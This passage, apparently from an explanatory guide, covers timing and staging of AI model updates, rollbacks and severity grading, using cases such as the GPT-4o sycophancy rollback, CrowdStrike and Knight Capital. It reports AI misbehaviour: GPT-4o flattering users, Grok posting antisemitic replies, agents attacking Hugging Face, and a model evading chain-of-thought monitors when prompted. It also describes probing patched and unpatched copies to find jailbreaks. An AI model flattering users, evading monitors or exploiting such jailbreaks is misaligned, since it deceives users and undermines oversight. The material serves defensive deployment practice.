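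If the systems update at the same time, the others' demands are zero in the first round, so each system sets its own to 2.6. In the next round the others' demands total 5.2, so each system sets its own to 2.6 − 0.8 × 5.2 = −1.56. The round after that gives about 5.1. Every round multiplies the distance from balance by 1.6 and reverses its direction.

If the systems update in turn, the first requests 2.6. The second adjusts for this and requests 0.52, and the third requests about 0.10. Later rounds gradually even out the shares.

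| Round | At once: each system | In turn: first | In turn: second | In turn: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1.56 | 2.10 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5.10 | 1.73 | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| 10 | −108.95 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The total is already about 3.2 after one round of turns, close to the balance of 3. The shares take longer to become fair, and until then the system that went first has the advantage.

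Because real systems' demand can't fall below zero, simultaneous updating gives 2.6, 0, 2.6, 0 and so on, so all three systems crowd in and then leave together. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, prove that this is typical of a classic economic model in which firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. If quantities can't be negative, firms that update at once end up either at a balance or in a two-step cycle, while firms that update in turn always reach a balance.

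Whether simultaneous updating works depends on the number of systems as well as the strength of their responses. In the economic model, a firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit that its rivals add. Liu and colleagues cite an older result that, without the floor at zero, two such firms settle, three swing back and forth forever, and four or more become increasingly unstable. Identical systems like these settle if the strength of each one's response, multiplied by the number of other systems, is below one. For two, three and four firms, the product is 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In the illustration, it is 0.8 with two systems and 1.6 with three, so adding the third system makes simultaneous updating fail.

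### What taking turns depends on

Taking turns works in the illustration because the systems affect one another equally and each responds by less than one unit to a unit of change elsewhere. A single measure of imbalance then falls whenever any one system updates. Game theorists call a situation with such a shared measure a potential game. If the response were 1.2 instead of 0.8, with the constant raised to 3.4 to keep the balance at 1 each, the first system to update would take 3.4 and the other two would get nothing. Further turns wouldn't change this.

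The effect of each update must also show up in the next system's data before that system takes its turn. If drivers take a week to change their habits after a new forecast, three mapping apps that update on successive days are effectively updating together.

Taking turns also fails when the effects reinforce one another, as when pricing programs raise their prices because others have raised theirs. Suppose three systems start at zero, and each sets its value to 2.6 plus 0.8 times the others' total. When all update at once, each value is 2.6 after the first round and 6.76 after the second. Taking turns speeds up the escalation, with values of 2.6, 4.68 and 8.42 in the first round, because each system responds to increases made earlier in that round. To stop the escalation, the developers would have to weaken the link between the systems or cap the values.

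The order of turns can matter too. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) compares a fixed order with a random one across games in general, including those without a shared measure of imbalance. Play settled less often under the fixed order, because it makes cycles harder for players to escape. Developers who stagger their updates might therefore do better to vary the order than to repeat it every month.

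Simultaneous updating can work, even among many systems. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025), Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb simulated potential games with random payoffs. With three or more players, simultaneous updating usually led quickly to an equilibrium. With two players who had many options, they proved that play soon falls into a two-step cycle. This is the reverse of the economic model, where two firms settle and three don't, probably because the firms all push one price in the same direction, while players with random payoffs have no common resource to overshoot. The number of systems is therefore a poor guide to whether simultaneous updates will settle, unless the developer also knows how the systems affect one another.

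Taking smaller steps is an alternative to taking turns. Suppose the three systems in the illustration update at once but move only halfway to their preferred demand. Their demands go from 0 to 1.3, then 0.91, then about 1.03, so they settle much faster than they would by taking turns. This only requires each developer to limit its own system's step, so it may suit rivals who can't agree on a schedule. But a developer that expects the others to take smaller steps has a reason to move the full distance.

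### When versions must match

When systems update in turn, old and new versions run side by side for a while. This is dangerous if they interpret the same message differently.

In 2012 Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost over $460 million after one of its eight servers missed an update. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The servers ran a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that triggered the new code.

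Knight had used the same flag years earlier to switch on a function called Power Peg. It stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

Knight began copying the new code to the servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

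Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers, now back on the old code, started running Power Peg too, and the losses grew. To prevent this, the staff would have had to stop the flagged orders first or disconnect the router, and Knight had no written guidance on when to do that.

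Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

Knight was probably right to copy the new code to its eight servers in stages, as a precaution. The trouble started when flagged orders reached a server without the new code. Knight could have checked all eight servers before accepting any flagged orders. Using a new flag would have been safer still, since the old code would not have recognised it.

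AI agents can have the same problem. If a customer ran the old and new versions of Google's Antigravity agent from a shared task queue, a request that used the new tool names and input formats could fail when an old program received it. The customer could avoid this by first updating every program to accept both formats, then switching the agents over, and finally removing the old format.

Security fixes are another reason to update together. If a developer fixes only some copies of a model, attackers can send the same requests to fixed and unfixed copies, see which ones only the fixed copies refuse, and use those requests on the unfixed ones. Publishing an explanation of the fix makes this easier. Anthropic avoided this problem when it introduced Fable 5's new classifier, because the suspension had already taken every copy offline, but customers went without the model for almost three weeks.

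### When one fault reaches everyone

Updating together also spreads a bad update to everyone at once, as when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same system. If products from different companies all run on one model, a fault in that model can affect all of them on the same day, even though the products may look independent.

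Suppose ten products run on one model, and an update has a 4 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that breaks every product using it. If all ten switch on the same day, the average number of broken products is 0.4. The average would be the same if each product ran on its own model with its own 4 per cent risk, but there would almost always be working alternatives. With the shared model, there is a 4 per cent chance that all ten fail together, which would leave patients with nowhere else to go if the products were triage tools at ten hospitals.

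Switching the products one a day also reduces the average number of failures, provided that the first failure shows within a day and halts the remaining switches. Then at most one product breaks, and the average falls from 0.4 to 0.04. But good updates arrive later. The second product waits one day and the tenth waits nine, for a total of 45 days across the ten products. Since 96 per cent of updates are good, products go without an improvement for an expected total of about 43 days, in exchange for 0.36 fewer failures. Taking turns is therefore worthwhile if one failure does more harm than leaving one product without a good update for about 120 days.

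A routine improvement in writing style easily meets this condition, because nobody is much worse off without it. A fix for a security hole that attackers are already using probably doesn't, since each day's delay could do as much harm as a failure.

Snapshots stagger updates because each customer decides when to move to the next one. But a shutdown date can force customers to move together. When Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to 3.8 Flash, for example, it moved all the remaining customers at once. These customers had waited longest, perhaps because they were the most cautious. A developer could avoid this by moving the remaining customers in several groups.

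Staggering updates doesn't protect against a fault that both the old and the new version have. Two versions of a model may share most of their training data, and even models from competing developers may fail on the same questions. Suppose a firm uses a second model to check the first, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 5 per cent, and the check catches only half of the first model's errors. Before relying on a second model, a firm should therefore test both on the same cases and count the errors they share, even if the models come from different developers.

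### Choosing the timing

The choice depends on whether running different versions side by side does more harm than changing everything at once.

| Situation | Timing |
|---|---|
| Systems compete for a resource and respond strongly to one another | In turn, or together in small steps |
| Systems reinforce one another's changes | Weaken the link or cap the changes first |
| Copies exchange messages or share settings | Install in stages, switch on together |
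| The update closes a hole that attackers can find | Together, as soon as tests allow |
| Separate products run on one model | In turn, with time to notice a fault |

A developer that runs several systems can test how strongly they respond to one another by changing one slightly and measuring how far the others move once they have adjusted. If each of three similar systems moves 0.3 units for every unit of change in another, multiplying that response by the number of other systems gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This is below 1, so updating them together should be safe. With five systems the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the developer should update them in turn or in smaller steps. Developers should repeat the test when they add a system and treat the result as approximate, because real responses are rarely so uniform.

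One update can fall under two rows of the table. Suppose a new version of a scheduling system closes a security hole and also changes how much computing capacity the system requests. The developer should split the update in two, send the security fix to every copy at once, and introduce the new demand rule one system at a time. If the two changes can't be separated, as with a single set of retrained weights, the developer can release the new weights everywhere and temporarily limit how far each system may change its demand.

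## What does releasing an update in stages catch, and what does it miss?

In a staged deployment, the developer gives the new version to a few users first, watches what happens, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This catches common faults that appear quickly. It can miss faults that are rare, that take weeks to do harm, or that nobody is measuring.

### From test to full release

At each stage, the developer needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop the release. Without one, staff who have worked on an update for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

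The first stage is offline testing, in which the developer runs the new version on stored questions and compares its scores with the old version's. The developer should stop the release if a safety score falls below a set level, or if ordinary scores drop by more than chance would explain. Offline tests put no users at risk and can include dangerous requests that rarely occur in real traffic, but they contain only the questions somebody thought to write.

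In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's answers. The developer stops the release if the new version crashes, slows down or refuses far more often than the old one. Shadow running can't show how a conversation with the new version would have developed, because the user is replying to the old version. It is also awkward for agents, since a shadow copy mustn't send an email or delete a file a second time.

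Next, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1 per cent chosen at random. Engineers call this first group a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Comparing the group with similar users on the old version is called an A/B test. The developer should return the group to the old version if crashes, complaints or safety flags exceed the old version's by a set margin.

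The developer then widens access, for example to 5, 25 and 50 per cent, and waits at each level. Some faults appear only at this stage, because they depend on heavy load or affect groups too small to show up earlier. The wait should be long enough to collect results from the slowest measure. If user complaints take three days to reach the people running the release, a developer who widens access every day will do so before seeing complaints about the previous level.

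At full release, the developer loses its comparison group unless it keeps some users on the old version. It still needs to set a limit for each measure beyond which it will roll back or repair the update.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a new version does serious harm in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n conversations contain no such harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/p conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm at least once.

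If the harm occurs once in a million conversations, that means three million conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would reach that number in three days with a 1 per cent stage, in about seven hours at 10 per cent, and in a month at 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that someone recognises each case of the harm. If monitoring picks up only one case in ten, the 1 per cent stage has to last 30 days.

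A larger first stage is faster, but it does more damage before the developer learns of the fault. Suppose each harm takes five days to be reported to the developer. At full release, the faulty version causes about 100 harms a day, or about 500 before the first report arrives. In a 1 per cent stage, it causes about one a day, or about six by the time of the first report. A small stage helps mostly because of this delay. If the developer learned of every harm immediately, it could stop after the first one at any stage size.

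Usually the old version does some harm too, and the developer has to find out whether the rate has gone up. Suppose the old rate is known to be one per million, and let m be the number of cases expected at that rate. Such counts vary by about the square root of their expected value. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the developer should raise the alarm only above m + 1.645√m. If the rate has doubled, the expected count is 2m, and an 80 per cent chance of catching this requires the alarm level to be no higher than 2m − 0.84√(2m). The two expressions are equal when √m is about 2.8, so m is about 8, which takes eight million conversations. (An exact calculation gives about nine million, because cases come in whole numbers.)

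The same method gives the figures for other increases, except that the tenfold figure comes from exact counts.

| Increase from one per million | Conversations needed | Time in a stage of one million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 0.3 million | 7 hours |
| Doubling | 8 million | 8 days |
| By half | 29 million | 29 days |
| By a tenth | 640 million | 21 months |

The developer can reasonably treat the old rate as known here, because 99 per cent of users are still on the old version and supply plenty of data. Testing only once, at the end, also limits false alarms. If the developer instead tests each day's data separately for ten days, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. Tracking many measures at once also raises this chance. The developer may accept a higher chance of a false alarm when the harm is severe, since a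 false alarm only delays the update.

Random selection can also miss small groups. If an update garbles answers in a language that only 200 users speak, a 1 per cent stage will include two of them on average and has a 13 per cent chance of including none. The developer can avoid this by taking a larger share of each small group.

A short stage misses harms that build up slowly, however many users it includes. If a new version leads some people to depend on it emotionally after a month of daily use, a ten-day stage will show no cases. The developer can only wait longer before releasing the update widely, or release it and keep a random group on the old version for two or three months as a comparison, which leaves that group without the improvement during that time.

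### The flattering GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through most of these steps, and OpenAI still had to roll it back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

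Sycophancy is the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's tests for deciding on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some said this one felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style, and the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results, despite the unease of a few staff, and later called this the wrong decision.

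A bigger A/B test would probably have given the same wrong result with more statistical confidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. The update had been trained partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophantic models can tailor answers to the quirks of the people judging them, so that the answers seem better without being better. If training has pushed a model in this direction, asking users whether they like it will not reveal the problem. A developer should judge an update at least partly on measures that were not used to train it.

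OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

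The GPT‑4o update had gone from its first users to everyone in about a day, and its flattery became clear as a problem two days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had held the release at 5 per cent of users over the weekend, about 25 million people would have had the flattering version. The company might not have noticed the problem itself, because its test users had liked the update. But that many people would probably have complained enough in public to alert it, and the other 475 million would not have received the update.

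Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some updates early. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

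These are good changes, although giving testers more power will hold back some harmless updates. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily in training is harder to keep, because an A/B test that lasts a few days cannot measure it. The company would need to follow some users for much longer.

### A fault that any stage would have caught

In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers. The fault was easy to see, but the company didn't release the update in stages.

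CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack. According to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version released in February 2024 could use a new type of detection rule. The new type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed, because the early rules and the 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike sent out several files with rules of this type without trouble.

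On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which needed a real value in the 21st and last field. The program that checks such files passed them because it was also designed for 21 values, but the sensor received only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, the computer crashed.

The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it reached about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that they included machines in hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but didn't repair machines already stuck restarting. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of sensors to be back online.

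If the first stage had contained 1 per cent of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike would have known very soon. Each machine crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a message of the relevant kind, so even a short wait before the next stage would have been enough. By the 3/p rule, a fault that crashed only one machine in a thousand would probably have shown up within the first 3,000 machines.

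CrowdStrike released these files quickly because it used them to respond to new methods of attack and regarded them as configuration data, separate from the sensor's code. Since the incident, it has sent new rules to a test group and then to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each, and customers can choose when to receive them. An hour's delay slightly reduces protection against new attacks, which seems a small drawback here.

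A new system prompt or classifier threshold can affect every conversation at once, so AI developers should release it in stages, even if they think of it as data rather than code. The stages can be as short as a few minutes.

### Choosing the first users by trust

The staged releases discussed so far start with a random sample of users. Developers can also hold back some of a system's capabilities, or release it first to people they trust. Both methods are mainly meant to prevent misuse.

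The best-known early example of a staged release in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Anyone could download each version on release, so the stages limited how capable the public model was, not how many people could use it. Once people had copied a version, OpenAI could not take it back and could only decide not to publish the next one.

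Releasing an update to randomly chosen accounts offers little protection against misuse. If the first stage covers 1 per cent of accounts, an attacker with 300 accounts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one into it. Restricting access to trusted organisations keeps most attackers out, but the developer then learns little about how the public will use the system. A trial with software companies, for example, is unlikely to include lonely teenagers who talk to the model every night.

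In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before an American model's launch. The request followed the suspension of Fable 5 and an executive order on voluntary early access for the government, which could last up to 30 days (Fortune, 2026). In April, Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners, The Information reported.

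OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying companies need no permission and make their own release decisions.

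OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that one purpose of the preview was to learn whether the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. The 20 trusted companies in the preview were well placed to find this out, but they were a small sample. If none of them had reported a problem, OpenAI could have been 95 per cent confident only that such problems affected less than about 14 per cent of companies, and only if the 20 were typical. The companies also couldn't show how well the safeguards would resist attackers. To test that, OpenAI relied on outside experts and on automated attacks, which used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time.

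When OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it limited both who could use the model and what they could do with it. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The model went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but most of them could not use it for advanced security work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says access for that work would start with a small group of testers and then expand to the programme's Daybreak Blue tier.

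OpenAI expected the safeguards to block more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to loosen them over time. Starting strict is sensible when misuse could be severe, because the developer can learn from users' complaints which blocks are unnecessary. If it starts with loose safeguards, it may learn that they are inadequate through an attack.

The later stages depend on monitoring. OpenAI uses tools to check all of Astra's work for signs of unauthorised behaviour, partly by reading its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so there is no sign that it evades monitors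 unprompted. But if a model can evade monitoring, a stage that raises no alarms is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

The same overview describes a pre-release simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is useful evidence about fairly common faults, but a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have a 58 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of that size.

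### Do small updates need stages?

A developer that releases many small updates may doubt that it needs stages, because each release is in effect a stage for the next. The old version has already served everyone for days or weeks, and the new one barely differs from it, so most of what the developer has learned from it still applies.

The figures above support part of this argument. If ten updates in a row each raise the rate of a harm by 7 per cent, the rate nearly doubles. But detecting a single 7 per cent rise from a rate of one per million would take about 1.3 billion conversations, or 13 days of the entire service's traffic. A short stage cannot detect a rise that small, which is another reason to compare each version with a fixed baseline from weeks before.

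The argument fails when a small change has a large effect. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. CrowdStrike added two rules to a type of file it had already sent out several times. Neither developer knew beforehand that its update was dangerous, and releasing in stages is useful because developers misjudge which updates are dangerous.

A stage for a small update can also be short. Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, so sending 1 per cent of them to an update for an hour would cover about 167,000. That would give a 95 per cent chance of catching an obvious fault that occurs at least once in about 55,000 requests. The extra hour would noticeably slow Tab's two-hour training cycle, but half an hour would still catch faults twice as common.

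### Who gets to go first

Releasing an update in stages treats some users differently from others, and when a trusted group goes first, its early access can be valuable. The companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had the model 13 days before their competitors. OpenAI itself objected that such arrangements keep the best tools from other users, including people who defend computer systems, and said the arrangements should not become the long-term default.

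Early access to a security model can decide who finds a flaw first. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the programme's tier for offensive security testing. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that this gives large firms time to check their systems. But those firms depend on open-source software maintained by independent volunteers, who will still have to cope without corporate security budgets when similar models become widely available. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

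OpenAI responds by sharing the model's benefits more widely than the model itself. It says it spends significant computing power on finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. One such project prepared patches for 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, at a cost of $1.2 million. The company has also given access to public bodies, and *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and several national agencies among them. This helps, but OpenAI still chooses which organisations and software get attention. It would meet O'Shei's objection more directly by offering access to the maintainers of widely used open-source projects, whether or not they can afford a contract.

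Releasing an update first to randomly chosen users shares its benefits more fairly than releasing it to volunteers, but exposes people to the new version's faults without asking them. Volunteers, as in OpenAI's planned alpha phase, have agreed to the risk. But they are likely to be enthusiasts who use the system in unusual ways, so a developer that tests only on them may miss problems that other users would have. The developer could start with volunteers to find the obvious faults, then move to a small random sample before widening access further.

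## When should a model be rolled back, and why may that fail?

Some faults are discovered only after a new version has reached every user. The developer can then roll back to an old version, release a corrected one, pause the system or restrict part of it. Rolling back is often the quickest way to stop the harm while keeping the service running. But it requires an old version that still works, and it doesn't undo what the new version has already done.

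### The range of responses

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can respond when a dangerous model has passed its tests, or when a model becomes dangerous after release because users find new ways to extend it. The paper adapts methods from cybersecurity and sorts the possible restrictions into five kinds.

| Restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
| On users | Block certain accounts, or everyone outside an approved list |
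| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| On features | Filter answers, or stop the model from setting its own sub-goals |
| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or remove tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it |

Developers can combine these measures. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the current model only for approved safety-critical customers and rolling everyone else back to the previous generation until the developer has a remedy.

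The milder options matter because a shutdown can break products built on the model. A developer that can only shut the model down or do nothing may wait too long to act.

The framework has four phases. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting and decides who may act. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers who can't go without the service, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In monitoring, it watches for signs of trouble and sorts real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it first contains the problem, for example by closing an account, and then fixes the cause. In recovery, it tests the fix, decides whether to restore the service, tells customers what happened and reviews why its earlier checks failed.

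Deciding in advance who may act saves time in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3 per cent of answers draw complaints. By five o'clock the security team has found the pattern, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. O'Brien and colleagues compare this with Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

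Developers have since adopted many of these measures, though not necessarily because of this framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have limited their strongest security models to approved customers. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company can better restrict such work to people it trusts. Anthropic also runs a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

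OpenAI has expanded its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the new monitoring runs on every token that a model produces. SmarterX, a firm that produces a podcast on AI, reports that the goal is an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

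Developers have published much less about their preparations, such as the thresholds at which they would withdraw a model or the fallbacks they have agreed on with hospitals and power companies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting fallbacks into contracts. They also recommend exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer doesn't restore a dangerous model to avoid a penalty.

### Comparing a rollback with a repair

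The following rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Roll back if

(new harm rate − old harm rate) × (time to fix − time to roll back) > cost of reverting.

Users have the faulty version until the rollback is complete, just as they would if the developer waited for a fix. From then until the fix would have arrived, the rollback reduces the rate of harm from that of the faulty version to that of the earlier one. Reverting also takes staff time, disrupts customers and removes improvements that users had gained.

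Suppose the new version does 50 units of harm an hour and the old version did 5. A fix takes 72 hours and a rollback takes 24, so rolling back avoids 45 units an hour for 48 hours, or 2,160 units. If reverting itself causes 1,000 units of harm, the developer should roll back. But if the old version has a known flaw that raises its harm to 35 units an hour, rolling back avoids only 15 × 48 = 720 units, and the developer should fix the new version instead.

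The old version's past record can understate the harm it would do now, for example if attackers have since learned of a security hole that the new version closed.

The time to fix is usually the least certain number. Engineers have to find the cause of a fault before they can repair it, but they can roll back as soon as they know which update to undo. In the first example, if they expect a fix within 36 hours, they will calculate that rolling back saves only 540 and will fix forward instead. That will be the wrong choice if the fix takes 72 hours. The developer can limit this risk by preparing the rollback while the engineers work on the fix.

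The rollback may also fail. Suppose a failed attempt still costs 1,000 and leaves the faulty version running until the fix arrives. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected saving in the first example is 1,728, so the attempt is worthwhile. If staff are also only 60 per cent sure that the update caused the harm, the chance that a rollback helps drops to 48 per cent. The expected saving is then about 1,037, just above the 1,000 cost.

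A pause is usually faster than a rollback or a fix. While the system is off, it does no harm, but users lose the service. In the example, pausing for the 24 hours before the rollback makes sense if losing the service causes less than 50 units of harm per hour. A chatbot that jokes with people on a social network easily meets this condition, but a tool that sorts emergency calls may not, unless its users have a fallback.

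### Letting severity set the response

The rule treats harm as a single number, but 50 clumsy answers are much less serious than 50 successful attacks on hospitals. Developers therefore need to decide how to grade severity, preferably before an incident, when nobody has a reason to argue for a lower grade.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic and its partners began drafting after the Fable 5 suspension, rates the severity of jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

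A jailbreak's CJS level depends on four scores: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. If the jailbreak gives attackers no more capability than their existing tools, it gets CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

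A jailbreak's score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have received a high score. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0. A developer can therefore use the scores to decide when to lift a restriction as well as when to impose one.

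Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism, but published criticism from outside the partnership is hard to find. Because the scale adds scores together, a strong technique known to one researcher can get the same total as a weak one that everybody knows. The two call for different responses, because the strong technique becomes far more dangerous if it leaks. Discoverability is also hard to judge, since a developer can't know who else has found the technique. And if each developer scores jailbreaks of its own models, it has a commercial reason to start with low scores.

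The partners haven't yet agreed how to respond to each level. The table below shows how a developer could link the scale to the restrictions O'Brien and colleagues describe.

| Level | Possible response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the finding |
| CJS-1 | Cover it in the next scheduled classifier update |
| CJS-2 | Retrain the classifier now and look for accounts using the technique |
| CJS-3 | Block the affected kind of task until the new classifier is ready |
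| CJS-4 | Limit the model to approved users, or pause it |

At the middle levels, the developer can also make its existing classifier stricter for a few days. Fable 5's classifiers already block some harmless requests so that they are more likely to catch harmful ones, and Anthropic can adjust the size of this safety margin.

An older model may be open to the same jailbreak, so the table does not include rollback. Rolling back would still help if the older model were much less capable, since attackers would gain less from it.

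### How long faults last

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally restored old instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

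Anyone could see these posts, so detection took only a night. xAI could have acted faster after that. If staff noticed at 8 a.m., for example, Grok kept posting for another seven hours. xAI ran experiments to find the lines that caused the behaviour, but it could have disabled the bot before identifying them. It paused the bot and then repaired it, removing the old code, restructuring the system and publishing the new instructions.

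In 2016 Microsoft took 16 hours to withdraw Tay, a chatbot that had become abusive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on Tay then, and worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that other firms have built on.

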